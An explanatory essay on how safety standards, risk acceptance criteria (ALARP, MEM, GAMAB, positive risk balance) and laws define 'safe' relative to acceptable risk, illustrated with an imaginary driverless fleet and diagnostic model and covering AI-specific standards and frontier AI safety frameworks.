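ICAO defines safety as a state in which the risks of aviation are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", as quoted by Transportstyrelsen. *Acceptable Level of Safety* (2025), from the aviation reference work SKYbrary, explains that acceptable means acceptable to society. Another ICAO version, quoted in DNV's *Safety is our Top Priority?*, requires operators to keep the risk at or below that level through "a continuing process" of finding hazards and managing risks. A hospital that followed this version would have to keep counting misses after it installed the model, so it might notice that the new scanner had made things worse.

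Transportstyrelsen also reproduces a 2018 glossary entry that defines safety as "the antonym of risk", so that high safety means low risk and vice versa. Möller, Hansson and Peterson had rejected this definition in the title of their 2006 paper.

### What the documents on AI add

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mostly assumes that engineers can specify what software should do and check the code against the specification. This assumption does not fit a neural network, because nobody wrote the rule it follows. ISO and IEC addressed the problem in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which distinguishes three ways of using AI.

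Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides when a car should brake for a pedestrian. They can use conventional software, such as a simple distance rule that overrides a network driving the car, to guard equipment that AI controls. Or they can use AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A conventional guard makes it much easier to argue that a system is safe, because most of the argument can rest on software that people wrote and can check. The guard helps less if it gets its distances from the same learned model that drives the car.

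The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 sets requirements, unlike the technical report it succeeds, which only informs. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and some general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will give examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

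IEC is also revising IEC 61508. The draft of part 4, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for classes of AI software. TR 5469 had introduced such classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. The draft scope that BSI published applies the standard to class I, and to class II in combination with TS 22440, but provides no route for class III.

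These classes sort AI by how well engineers can find out whether it is safe, so a technology might fail because they can't find out, even if its actual risk were low. The classes therefore partly address the concern with deficient knowledge that Möller found missing from the usual definition of safety. The underlying definition is still relative, since IEC states that it developed the new edition according to Guide 51. The vote on part 2 was due to close on 13 November 2026.

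ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) for cars, in 2024. A February 2026 list of new projects from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) includes proposals to turn it into a series, with definitions in part 1 and general requirements in part 2. In its outline of part 2, ISO describes the risk as "undesired safety-related behaviour at the vehicle level due to AI errors".

The qualification "at the vehicle level" is important. If the detector mistakes a parked ambulance for a delivery van, the car may steer around it just as it would if the detector were right. If it makes the same mistake when an ambulance approaches a junction with its siren on, the car may fail to give way. To measure the risk, engineers therefore need to know what the car does after each error, as well as how many errors the model makes.

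### The American military standard

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, defines safety in terms that sound absolute, as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Taken literally, this means that no aircraft with fuel in its tanks is safe. Nancy Leveson quotes the definition in *Safety III* (2020) and points out that it doesn't depend on how much it would cost to reduce losses.

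But the standard also defines system safety, the engineering work, as an effort "to achieve acceptable risk" within limits of effectiveness, time and cost (quoted in Fairley, Pyster and Squires, *System Safety*). Engineers rate each hazard by severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and by probability, from frequent to improbable. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. For example, a hazard that could kill someone but has a remote probability counts as serious. After the engineers have done what they can, an official must formally accept the remaining risk, and a higher risk needs a more senior official.

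In practice, the MIL-STD-882E process resembles Guide 51's loop, because in both, people reduce a risk until someone will accept it. They may then call the system safe under Guide 51, but under MIL-STD-882E they can say only that a named official has accepted a stated risk.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Leveson prefers the absolute definition. She criticizes, among other things, the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". She asks who decides what is reasonable, since a person who profits from a system may see this differently from a person it may injure. She says such questions depend on values, so engineering expertise cannot settle them. She would therefore define safety as freedom from losses and measure how close a system comes to that ideal.

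She also asks whether people would call their bank accounts secure if there were only two break-ins a month. The comparison is not quite fair, because hardly anyone would accept that many, so the account would also be insecure under a relative definition. But if thieves got into one account in a million each year, many people would call their accounts secure.

In the 2014 mailing-list discussion that began with words General Motors had told its staff to avoid, Leveson called it "ridiculous" to define "safe" as "acceptably safe". She then made a narrower complaint (Leveson, 2014, *words you cannot use at GM*). She accepts the phrase "acceptably safe" if the speaker explains what "acceptable" means, but objects when people define "safe" that way and then simply declare the system safe. This complaint is harder to answer, because the new doctor on the night shift hears that the chest-scan model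 is safe, never hears about the limit of 5, and concludes that the model catches everything.

Several engineers disagreed with her. Ladkin (2014) replied in the same thread that judging whether something is "acceptably safe" is the norm in Europe. Holloway argued that nothing is absolutely safe, so it is more honest to admit that every discussion of safety is about an acceptable level. Rae thought the word "acceptable" useful because it prompts people to ask "Acceptable to whom?" and on what information. Any car will spill fuel and catch fire if something hits it hard enough in the right way, yet at some point people decide to allow it on the road. Rae doubted that they would decide this sensibly if they refused to discuss the risk.

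Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the values of society rather than those of the manufacturer. However, it also lists cost effectiveness among the factors that can determine tolerable risk, and it allows the manufacturer to carry out the risk assessment, naming ISO 14971 as one possible basis, so a manufacturer may end up deciding what society's values are.

A regulator can correct for this. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* responds to Leveson's criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It points out that the company decides what goes into the argument, but the regulator scrutinises it. How much this scrutiny helps depends on whether the regulator understands the system and can refuse approval.

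*The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* (Rae, Megone and colleagues, 2015) describes a further difficulty inside companies, where contracts do not necessarily follow the boundaries of ethical responsibility. For example, one firm may know a learned model's training data and another the car, without either having a contract that makes it responsible for pedestrians.

Leveson's own definition does not avoid the choice altogether. Her more recent wording, in *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders". Here "unacceptable" applies to kinds of loss, whereas Guide 51 applies it to levels of risk. If the hospital's stakeholders decide that a death in the queue is an unacceptable loss, any condition that could lead to one is a hazard, however improbable. This keeps probability out of the definition, but someone still has to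 choose the stakeholders, and someone has to decide whether to use a system with remaining hazards.

Other critics accept a relative definition but think the car industry's version is too weak. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, reads "absence of unreasonable risk" as "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compares it to food, where something can be non-toxic without being edible.

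### Acceptable but not safe

Möller separates "safe" from "acceptable" because people can accept something risky without thinking it is safe. Suppose a patient will die within weeks without an operation that kills one patient in five. The patient may reasonably accept the risk, but neither the patient nor the surgeon would call the operation safe. Acceptability depends on what people gain and what alternatives they have, but a lack of alternatives does not make an operation less dangerous.

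The same can happen with a learned model. A remote clinic has no radiologist and sends its scans to a city, where they wait a week. The clinic might accept a model that misses 50 of every 1,000 urgent cases, because the other 950 patients would get help sooner. The city hospital, which accepts at most 5 misses per 1,000, would reject the same model. If the clinic's choice reflects what its society accepts, the model is safe there under Guide 51's definition. On Möller's view, the model is unsafe in both places but still worth using at the clinic.

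Engineers could fairly defend Guide 51's use of "safe" as a technical term whose definition explicitly mentions the context. But clause 4 of the guide warns that other readers will understand the word differently.

In the mailing-list discussion, Rothon (2014) thought it wise that the British safety regulator's document Ladkin had cited uses the term "acceptable risk" rather than "acceptably safe". After following Guide 51's loop to the end, the clinic could likewise tell its patients about the risk: the model misses 50 urgent cases in 1,000, and the clinic uses it because the alternative is a week's wait.

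## How the acceptable level of risk is set

The hospital with the chest-scan model accepts at most 5 missed cases in 1,000. Guide 51's only guidance on choosing that limit is to refer to the values of society, which are not written down anywhere. Regulators and engineers have therefore devised risk acceptance criteria that provide a procedure for choosing such limits. Several of the best-known criteria come from nuclear power and the railways, and developers of automated vehicles now use them too.

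An imaginary driverless fleet will help to compare them. Its cars drive 1 billion miles a year in a region of 2 million people, all of whom ride in the cars or use the roads around them. Crashes involving the fleet kill 8 people a year, and human drivers making the same trips would kill 11. On average, each person therefore has a 4 in a million chance of dying each year in a crash involving the fleet, compared with 5.5 in a million if humans drove instead. This example assumes the figures are exactly right, which in practice would be very hard to establish. The fleet is not absolutely safe, so the question is whether its risk is low enough.

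### Fixed ceilings

The simplest criterion is a maximum acceptable risk. If a regulator set the maximum at a 10 in a million chance of death per person per year, the fleet would pass, because its risk is 4 in a million.

Ceilings on risk are based on equity. They start from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to certain levels of protection, according to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out how it makes decisions. A risk above the limit is therefore unacceptable "whatever the benefits". HSE also reports a complaint that regulators who apply ceilings often plan for unrealistic worst cases and overestimate the risk.

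European railway rules limit failures instead of deaths. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) explains that if the failure of a technical system could directly cause a catastrophe, its makers need not reduce the risk further once it fails at most once in a billion operating hours. The fleet looks much worse by this standard. At an average of 25 mph, its cars drive 40 million hours a year, so 8 deaths a year is 200 deaths per billion hours. To meet a limit of one death per billion hours, the fleet could kill only one person every 25 years. The comparison is rough, because the railway figure applies to a single technical function and the fleet's deaths have many causes, but it shows that a fleet can be well below one accepted limit and far above another.

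Anyone applying a limit on acceptable risk has to check what it measures. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on automated driving, lists deaths per year and severe accidents per year among the possible risk criteria. It recommends a separate modelling step in which engineers match each risk to the right criterion before comparing the two.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) derives a limit on risk from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, 5- to 15-year-olds in rich countries. It requires that no new technical system add noticeably to that rate. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) includes MEM among the criteria widely used outside automated driving. Railway engineers usually put the rate at 2 deaths a year per 10,000 people. They assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allow each system a twentieth of the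 rate, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The fleet passes this test too. If the death rate fell to 1 in 10,000 and regulators updated the figure, the limit would drop to 5 in a million a year and the fleet would only just pass.

Risks add up, which is a problem for all ceilings of this kind. As Möller notes, a small risk still adds to the risks people already face, so adding it requires a reason. If ten companies ran identical fleets in the region, each fleet would stay at 4 in a million, but together they would expose people to a risk of 40 in a million, four times the ceiling. MEM divides by 20 to address this, but that works only if someone decides whether ten fleets count as ten systems or one.

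### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators combine a ceiling with a test of cost, under the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which Leveson criticised. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which is about sites with major accident hazards, traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. It sorts risks into three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What follows |
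| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops or changes, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | It may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Regulators usually ask for nothing more |

For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. ("Tolerable" and "acceptable" are synonyms in Guide 51, but not here.) HSE justifies the lower limit of 1 in a million as tiny compared with the risk of death people already face, which is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. It calls these figures guidelines, and its text on the nuclear document adds that other industries need not use exactly the same limits.

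HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in British mining and quarrying, a worker's risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 14,600, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The cost test in the middle band therefore usually determines what risk is acceptable. The fleet's risk is in this band, at one twenty-fifth of the upper limit and four times the lower one.

Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, applies the cost test to a factory. A type of machine kills 1 in 10,000 of its operators every year, and the factory has 1,000 operators, so the owner should expect one death every ten years. If the machines will run for another ten years, a modification that halves the risk will save half a life on average. Britain valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the owner has to make the modification if it costs less than £500,000.

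Suppose that a better night camera would prevent one of the fleet's 8 deaths each year for ten years. The benefit is worth £10 million on the same scale, so the company must fit the camera if it costs £6 million. It might have to fit it even at £12 million, because HSE allows regulators to give extra weight to safety, so that a company may refuse only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £500 million the company could refuse, and the fleet would satisfy ALARP while killing 10 people whom the camera would have saved. If the price later fell to £6 million, the fleet would no longer satisfy ALARP without the camera, which is why HSE expects companies to review tolerable risks periodically.

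(Applying ALARP to driverless cars is a stretch in any case. Wolff notes that the British scheme covered railways but not road travel. Britain was considering a train protection system that would cost nearly £100 million for each passenger life saved, when about 6 rail passengers a year were dying in accidents and about 3,500 people were dying on the roads.)

Averages can also hide the risk of very large accidents, so HSE has a separate limit for these. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from the risk posed by industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable. HSE considers the limit directly applicable only to major industrial sites.

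A similar limit would make sense for the fleet, because all its cars run the same model and can fail together. An average of eight deaths a year could come from eight separate crashes every year, or from one faulty software update every ten years that kills 80 people. That rate of faulty updates would be 500 times the Canvey Island limit.

### At least as good as what came before

Another approach is to compare a new system with an existing one. The French criterion *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) means "overall at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes it more strictly, as a requirement to exceed the safety and performance of existing or previous systems. European railway rules allow a similar comparison. Van Veen gives the example of station platforms, which builders have made in much the same way for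 over 170 years. If existing platforms are widely accepted as safe enough, a similar new one is acceptable too.

Positive risk balance applies this idea to driving by comparing automated cars with human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* connects it with the June 2017 recommendations of the German Ethics Commission on automated driving. To apply it before launch, engineers list the scenarios a car may meet within its operational design domain. For each scenario, they multiply its frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of that crash. They then add up the results and compare the total with the figure for human drivers. The fleet passes because its total is 8 deaths, compared with 11 for human drivers.

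*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the commission proposed other conditions, such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash. The industry mostly talks about the risk balance. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise both made it the main criterion in their public statements about safety.

GAMAB and positive risk balance give the same result for the first driverless fleet, which replaces human drivers, but they can differ for the second. If the company brings out a new model that kills 9 people a year, that model still has a positive risk balance against human drivers, but it fails GAMAB because it is less safe than the existing fleet.

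Even if everyone agrees to compare the fleet with human drivers, someone has to decide which drivers. The figure of 11 deaths includes drunk and reckless drivers. If careful, sober people would cause only 7 deaths on the same trips, the fleet is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful, sober one. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that UN and EU rules use a competently and carefully driven car as their benchmark. Driving conditions matter too, so a fleet that avoids snow and country lanes should be compared with people driving in town on a clear day.

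### Thresholds and baselines

Fixed ceilings, MEM and ALARP's limits are thresholds, or numbers that someone sets in advance. GAMAB and positive risk balance use a baseline, which is whatever risk the alternative carries. The fleet does fairly well under both:

| Criterion | Compared with | Result for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute safety | Zero risk | Fails: 8 deaths a year |
| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | Threshold | Passes: 4 in a million against 10 |
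| MEM | Threshold | Passes: 4 in a million against 10 |
| ALARP | Two thresholds and a cost test | Middle band: passes if no reasonably practicable improvement remains |
| GAMAB | Baseline: the system it replaces | Passes: 8 deaths against 11 |
| Positive risk balance | Baseline: human drivers | Passes: 8 deaths against 11 |

A ceiling and a baseline can easily give different results. The ten identical fleets together kill 80 people a year, which exceeds the ceiling of 1 in 100,000, but the human drivers they replace would have killed 110. A regulator who enforced the ceiling by keeping most of the cars off the road would cause up to 30 extra deaths a year, unless people also drove less. This is a strong argument for using a baseline when a new system replaces something dangerous that people would otherwise keep doing.

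The opposite can also happen. If automatic braking cut the deaths that human drivers cause from 11 to 7, the single fleet would fail positive risk balance even though its own risk stayed at 4 in a million.

A system that beats a baseline is safe in the relative sense only if the baseline is itself acceptable. Van Veen acknowledges that the European railway method assumes "that the current situation is safe". This is plausible for railways in western Europe, where serious accidents are rare, but much less so for roads.

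*The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (Tingvall and Lie, 2021) distinguishes between accepting the risk that people already seem to live with and setting an acceptable level in advance, as aviation, railways and medicine do. Road safety has traditionally accepted the existing risk, on the view that drivers choose to run it. Tingvall and Lie reject this approach because they think road users are mostly passive victims of the safety measures that others provide. They calculate that road risk would have to be 100 to 1,000 times lower than today's to meet the levels used elsewhere.

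For the fleet, this would mean one death every 9 to 91 years instead of 8 a year. A passenger in a driverless car is more passive than a driver, so the argument seems stronger for the fleet than for ordinary traffic. But if regulators held only the fleet to this standard, people would keep driving themselves, and 11 would die each year instead of 8. The standard makes more sense as a target for the whole road system, as in Vision Zero, than as a condition for allowing a safer car onto existing roads.

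### Who bears the risk

The comparison so far has counted all deaths together. Suppose that human drivers would kill 9 people in cars and 2 on foot, while the fleet would kill 4 in cars and 4 on foot, perhaps because its cars protect their passengers well but are bad at detecting people on dark streets. The total falls from 11 to 8, but twice as many pedestrians die.

Koopman and Widen give a more extreme example, in which total road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. They argue that some people would reasonably object despite the lower overall harm, so positive risk balance should not be the only criterion.

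Möller discusses a real case with the same structure. Cable barriers stop cars from running off the road and save many of the people in them. But a motorcyclist who hits the cables is generally much worse off than one who leaves the road. There are many more cars than motorcycles, so the barriers reduce expected harm. Möller asks whether it is then right to call the barriers safe regardless of what they do to motorcyclists. One can doubt this without claiming that the barriers make the road more dangerous, because it may be impossible to rank the road with barriers against the road without them.

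This objection is more serious for the fleet if the pedestrians and the passengers are different people. If everyone in the region rides and walks about equally, each person's total risk falls from 5.5 to 4 in a million, and nobody has much reason to object. Suppose instead that 200,000 people never ride in cars, perhaps because they cannot afford to, and that all the pedestrian deaths fall on them. Human drivers would kill 2 of them a year, which is exactly the ceiling of 1 in 100,000. The fleet would kill 4, twice the ceiling it met on average, so these people would bear more risk in order for others to bear less.

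Someone who judges safety by total deaths can reply that banning the fleet would save 2 pedestrians a year, but 5 more people in cars would die, and they have as much right to live. This is a serious reply, and the definition of relative safety does not rule it out. But it does not justify leaving the cars as they are if the company could fix their night vision, and a company that reports only the total has little reason to try.

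Regulators sometimes act on a risk even when its average level is acceptable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

One remedy is to apply the criterion to each group separately. As a precedent, a European Commission decision introduced railway safety targets so that safety would not decline "in any Member State". Under such a rule, fewer deaths in one country could not make up for more in another. With a similar rule for pedestrians, the fleet would fail until it killed no more than 2 of them a year.

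Cyclists, motorcyclists, children, wheelchair users and road workers at night could each reasonably count as a group, and almost any large change to the roads will make things slightly worse for somebody. If every possible group had a veto, hardly any improvement would pass. Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter, and this is again a decision about values.

### Constraints, or a wider idea of harm

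Koopman and Widen want to redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimising risk. A limit on total risk would be one constraint, and a positive risk balance could be another. Others might cap the risk to particular groups or require a car to obey traffic law.

They cite robotaxis in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents in which the vehicles interfered with its work. A robotaxi that stops when its software can't handle a situation may well reduce its own crash risk, but it can also block a fire engine. They also cite a driving system that its maker recalled because it was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and saved lives overall, they think people would still consider it an unreasonable risk because it automates breaking the law.

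Nolte and colleagues agree that a purely physical notion of harm is too narrow, but argue that existing definitions of risk already allow a wider one. If "harm" includes damage to anything that the people affected value, such as their mobility or respect for the law, the usual combination of probability and severity covers the blocked fire engine and the stop sign. They also think that Koopman and Widen's new term "loss" mainly moves the complexity elsewhere.

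Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state what it means rather than rely on a generous interpretation, because companies have a strong incentive to read it in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. This seems right as a point about drafting, since a company that could meet a requirement about "harm" by counting injuries would have little reason to count anything else.

The pedestrian deaths raise a deeper difficulty for the reply. They are already harm in the narrowest sense, and the ordinary sum already includes them. One could count the unfairness of the shift as a further harm, but then it would go into the total with everything else, and enough saved passengers could still outweigh it. A constraint works differently, because no number of saved passengers would permit the fleet to exceed the limit for pedestrians. (Fearnley and Habli, who want to keep "harm" close to injury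 and damage, might prefer constraints for another reason, since a separate rule about fairness leaves the meaning of harm alone.)

### General-purpose AI models

The fleet's miles, trips and deaths can be counted, but developers of the most capable general AI models, which people can use for almost anything, have much less data for setting an acceptable level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems with a definite purpose. It warns that the safety practices now emerging for general models often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

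In machine learning, marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what people could already do without it. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is low even if the instructions are dangerous. Marginal risk is a baseline criterion, so it has the usual weakness that the baseline may itself be unacceptable. If the baseline includes competitors' models, small increases in risk can also compound. Suppose that each company considers it acceptable to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten such releases, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. GAMAB has the opposite effect, since it requires each new system to be at least as safe as the one before it.

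Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

They also found few thresholds, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept to its own limit. The scores are based on written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests. The European Union's voluntary code for such models also lets developers set their own acceptance criteria, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026).

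van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, propose conditions that do not depend on a single number. They are writing about robots that go on learning after people start using them, whose behaviour will sometimes conflict with human values whatever the designers do. They argue that people should tolerate the residual risk only if it is limited, if the decision to accept it can be justified publicly, and if people can revise that decision later.

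A limited risk, in their sense, has credible bounds on the harm, including how many people it could affect and whether the damage is reversible. Justifying the risk means asking who bears it, whether they can get protection or compensation, and who had the power to accept it. The fleet's risk is hard to justify because the 200,000 people who only walk had no say and get no benefit. The last condition allows for changes that nobody foresaw. Their example is a playground that was safe until summers became so hot that children burned themselves on the equipment.

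These conditions don't specify how many deaths are too many, so they would have to supplement a threshold or a baseline. They do show a difference between the fleet and some general AI models. If the fleet turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can take its cars off the road the same day, whereas a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies.

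## Absolute and relative wording in law

A company can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but it has to obey the law. If it disagrees with a regulator about what the law means, a court decides. A law that requires a product to be "safe" without qualification may therefore leave a judge to decide whether the law allows any risk. Legal dictionaries don't settle that question. Nolte and colleagues note that *Ballantine's Law Dictionary* defines "safe" as "out of harm's way" and treats "reasonably safe" as a weaker notion.

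American courts dealt with the question twice in the 1980s, and their answers are a useful guide to newer laws on learned models.

### The Delaney clause and the benzene case

In 1958 the US Congress required food additives to be safe, which its committees explained as a reasonable certainty that no harm would result. This was a relative standard, but the law made an exception for cancer. Under the Delaney clause, named after the congressman who proposed it, no additive counts as safe if it is found to cause cancer "when ingested by man or animal". The dose makes no difference. (A carcinogen that the tests had missed could still stay on sale, so even this law did not achieve zero risk.)

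Congress put a similar clause in a 1960 law on colourings. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The FDA estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other, Orange No. 17. If all 240 million Americans had used Orange No. 17 for life, the expected number of cancers would have been no more than about 0.013. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled that the clause allowed no exception for them.

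As chemists learned to detect smaller traces of carcinogens, the clause applied to more products. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The clause still covers additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

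Banning an orange dye does little harm because people can manage without it. A similar clause that treated any diagnostic model as unsafe if it was found to miss an urgent case would ban all such models. Patients would then have to rely only on radiologists, who also miss cases.

The law in the benzene case was less explicit. Benzene causes leukaemia, and in 1978 the workplace safety agency OSHA cut the limit for it in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free", and observed that few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA first had to show that the old limit left workers with a significant risk.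 Stevens suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant and that a reasonable person might well consider 1 in 1,000 significant, which left the agency to use its judgement between two figures that differ by a factor of a million.

Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the law contained no such requirement, and that it would stop the agency from acting when the evidence was too thin to put a number on the risk. The objection has some force for learned models, which are often new and have little history of use. It matters less where the law makes the manufacturer prove its case before selling anything, as most of the laws below do. (OSHA later estimated the risk from benzene and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.)

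The two cases suggest that courts will enforce an absolute rule if the legislature clearly wrote one, but may read the word "safe" on its own as relative.

### "Unreasonable" risk in UN and EU driving rules

Nolte and colleagues examined how the UN, the EU, Germany and the UK use "safety" and "risk" in their rules on automated driving. UN Regulation 157 (2021) covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver. Both require a vehicle to be free of "unreasonable" risk, much as the car industry's standards do. Neither defines safety or risk, but both define "unreasonable" as a higher overall risk than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues therefore class both regulations as clearly relative.

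Regulation 157 also makes the comparison with a human driver concrete. It requires the car to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains that the regulation uses two mathematical models of a driver to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions in three types of motorway event.

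In one of these models, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 s more to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the automated car is travelling 10 m/s faster than the other car, the modelled driver in its place would close 11.5 m before braking, 5.5 m while the braking builds up and 3.9 m before the speeds match, about 21 m in total. A collision is therefore preventable, and the automated car must avoid it, if the other car cuts in 25 m ahead, but a crash after a cut-in 15 m ahead would not breach this requirement.

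The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria and gives 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. The imaginary driverless fleet kills 8 people in 40 million hours, or 2 per 10 million, which is twice the example figure but lower than the 2.75 per 10 million for human drivers making the same trips. The company could still seek approval, because the regulation allows other measures if the manufacturer shows that they leave no unreasonable risk.

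Nolte and colleagues find that neither regulation makes clear which harms count beyond those in accident statistics. They also find that Regulation 157 fails to tie the comparison with human drivers to the car's operational design domain, so a car that drives only on easy roads might benefit from being compared with people driving on difficult ones.

### The new global rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulators approved rules for automated driving in general. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it after sale, according to UN News (2026). The central principle also requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

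The regulators adopted identical rules under two international agreements because countries such as the United States and China do not belong to the older one, from 1958. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the vote, which was unanimous. The text is not yet law under that agreement. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, do so by the end of January 2027.

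The new rules rely on the manufacturer's safety case rather than a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies this as their main feature. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would call the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and regulators would not presume any approach is better than another. One company might compare its car with a model of a driver, as in Regulation 157, while another might check whether its car behaves as a good driver would.

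Some of this flexibility would be hard to avoid, since nobody could write a formula for every event on a city street. But two companies could choose different comparisons and both claim to meet the same standard, and a court would find those claims much harder to check than a claim to meet the 21 m figure in the example above.

"Unreasonable" may also need interpretation after a car goes on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes wording proposed by the engineering society SAE, under which a performance fault would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. Manufacturers would not have to treat every fault as a safety failure, but someone would still have to decide how frequent and how severe is too much.

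The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft global rules, including how they might relate to future American measures.

### Germany's two standards

Germany was the first country to regulate the approval of automated vehicles for its own market. Its implementing regulation, known as the AFGBV, contains both absolute and relative wording. The fleet, which kills 8 people a year where human drivers would kill 11, satisfies some clauses and, if a court takes the words literally, breaks others:

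| Clause | Requirement | The fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 4(1) | Operation must not endanger life and limb or impair traffic flow | Fails |
| Section 6(1) | The authority must revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out" | Fails |
| Section 9(2) | No significant danger beyond the general risk "typical of local road traffic" | Passes |
| Annex 1, part 2 | Tests must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones | Passes, if such tests exist |

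The two relative clauses also differ. A fleet that killed exactly 11 people a year would satisfy section 9, which requires only that the danger be no greater than usual, but no valid test could show it was safer than human drivers. Nolte and colleagues, whose translations are used here, call the regulation's notions of safety "openly inconsistent".

An engineer cannot satisfy the strict clauses by making the car more cautious. A car that stopped whenever it could not rule out hitting someone would hold up traffic, which section 4 also forbids. When a car can't continue, it enters a "minimal risk" state, for instance by stopping at the roadside. Another clause requires someone to remove the car from the road immediately if this state creates a hazard to traffic, but a stopped car nearly always creates some hazard. Taken literally, these clauses prohibit automated driving.

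Section 6 would be the most awkward for a court, because it requires, rather than allows, the authority to revoke the permit. If a pedestrian died, a lawyer could argue that the death proved that nobody had ruled out a hazard to life. A better record than human drivers would not be a defense for the fleet, just as the tiny risk from Orange No. 17 was not one under the Delaney clause.

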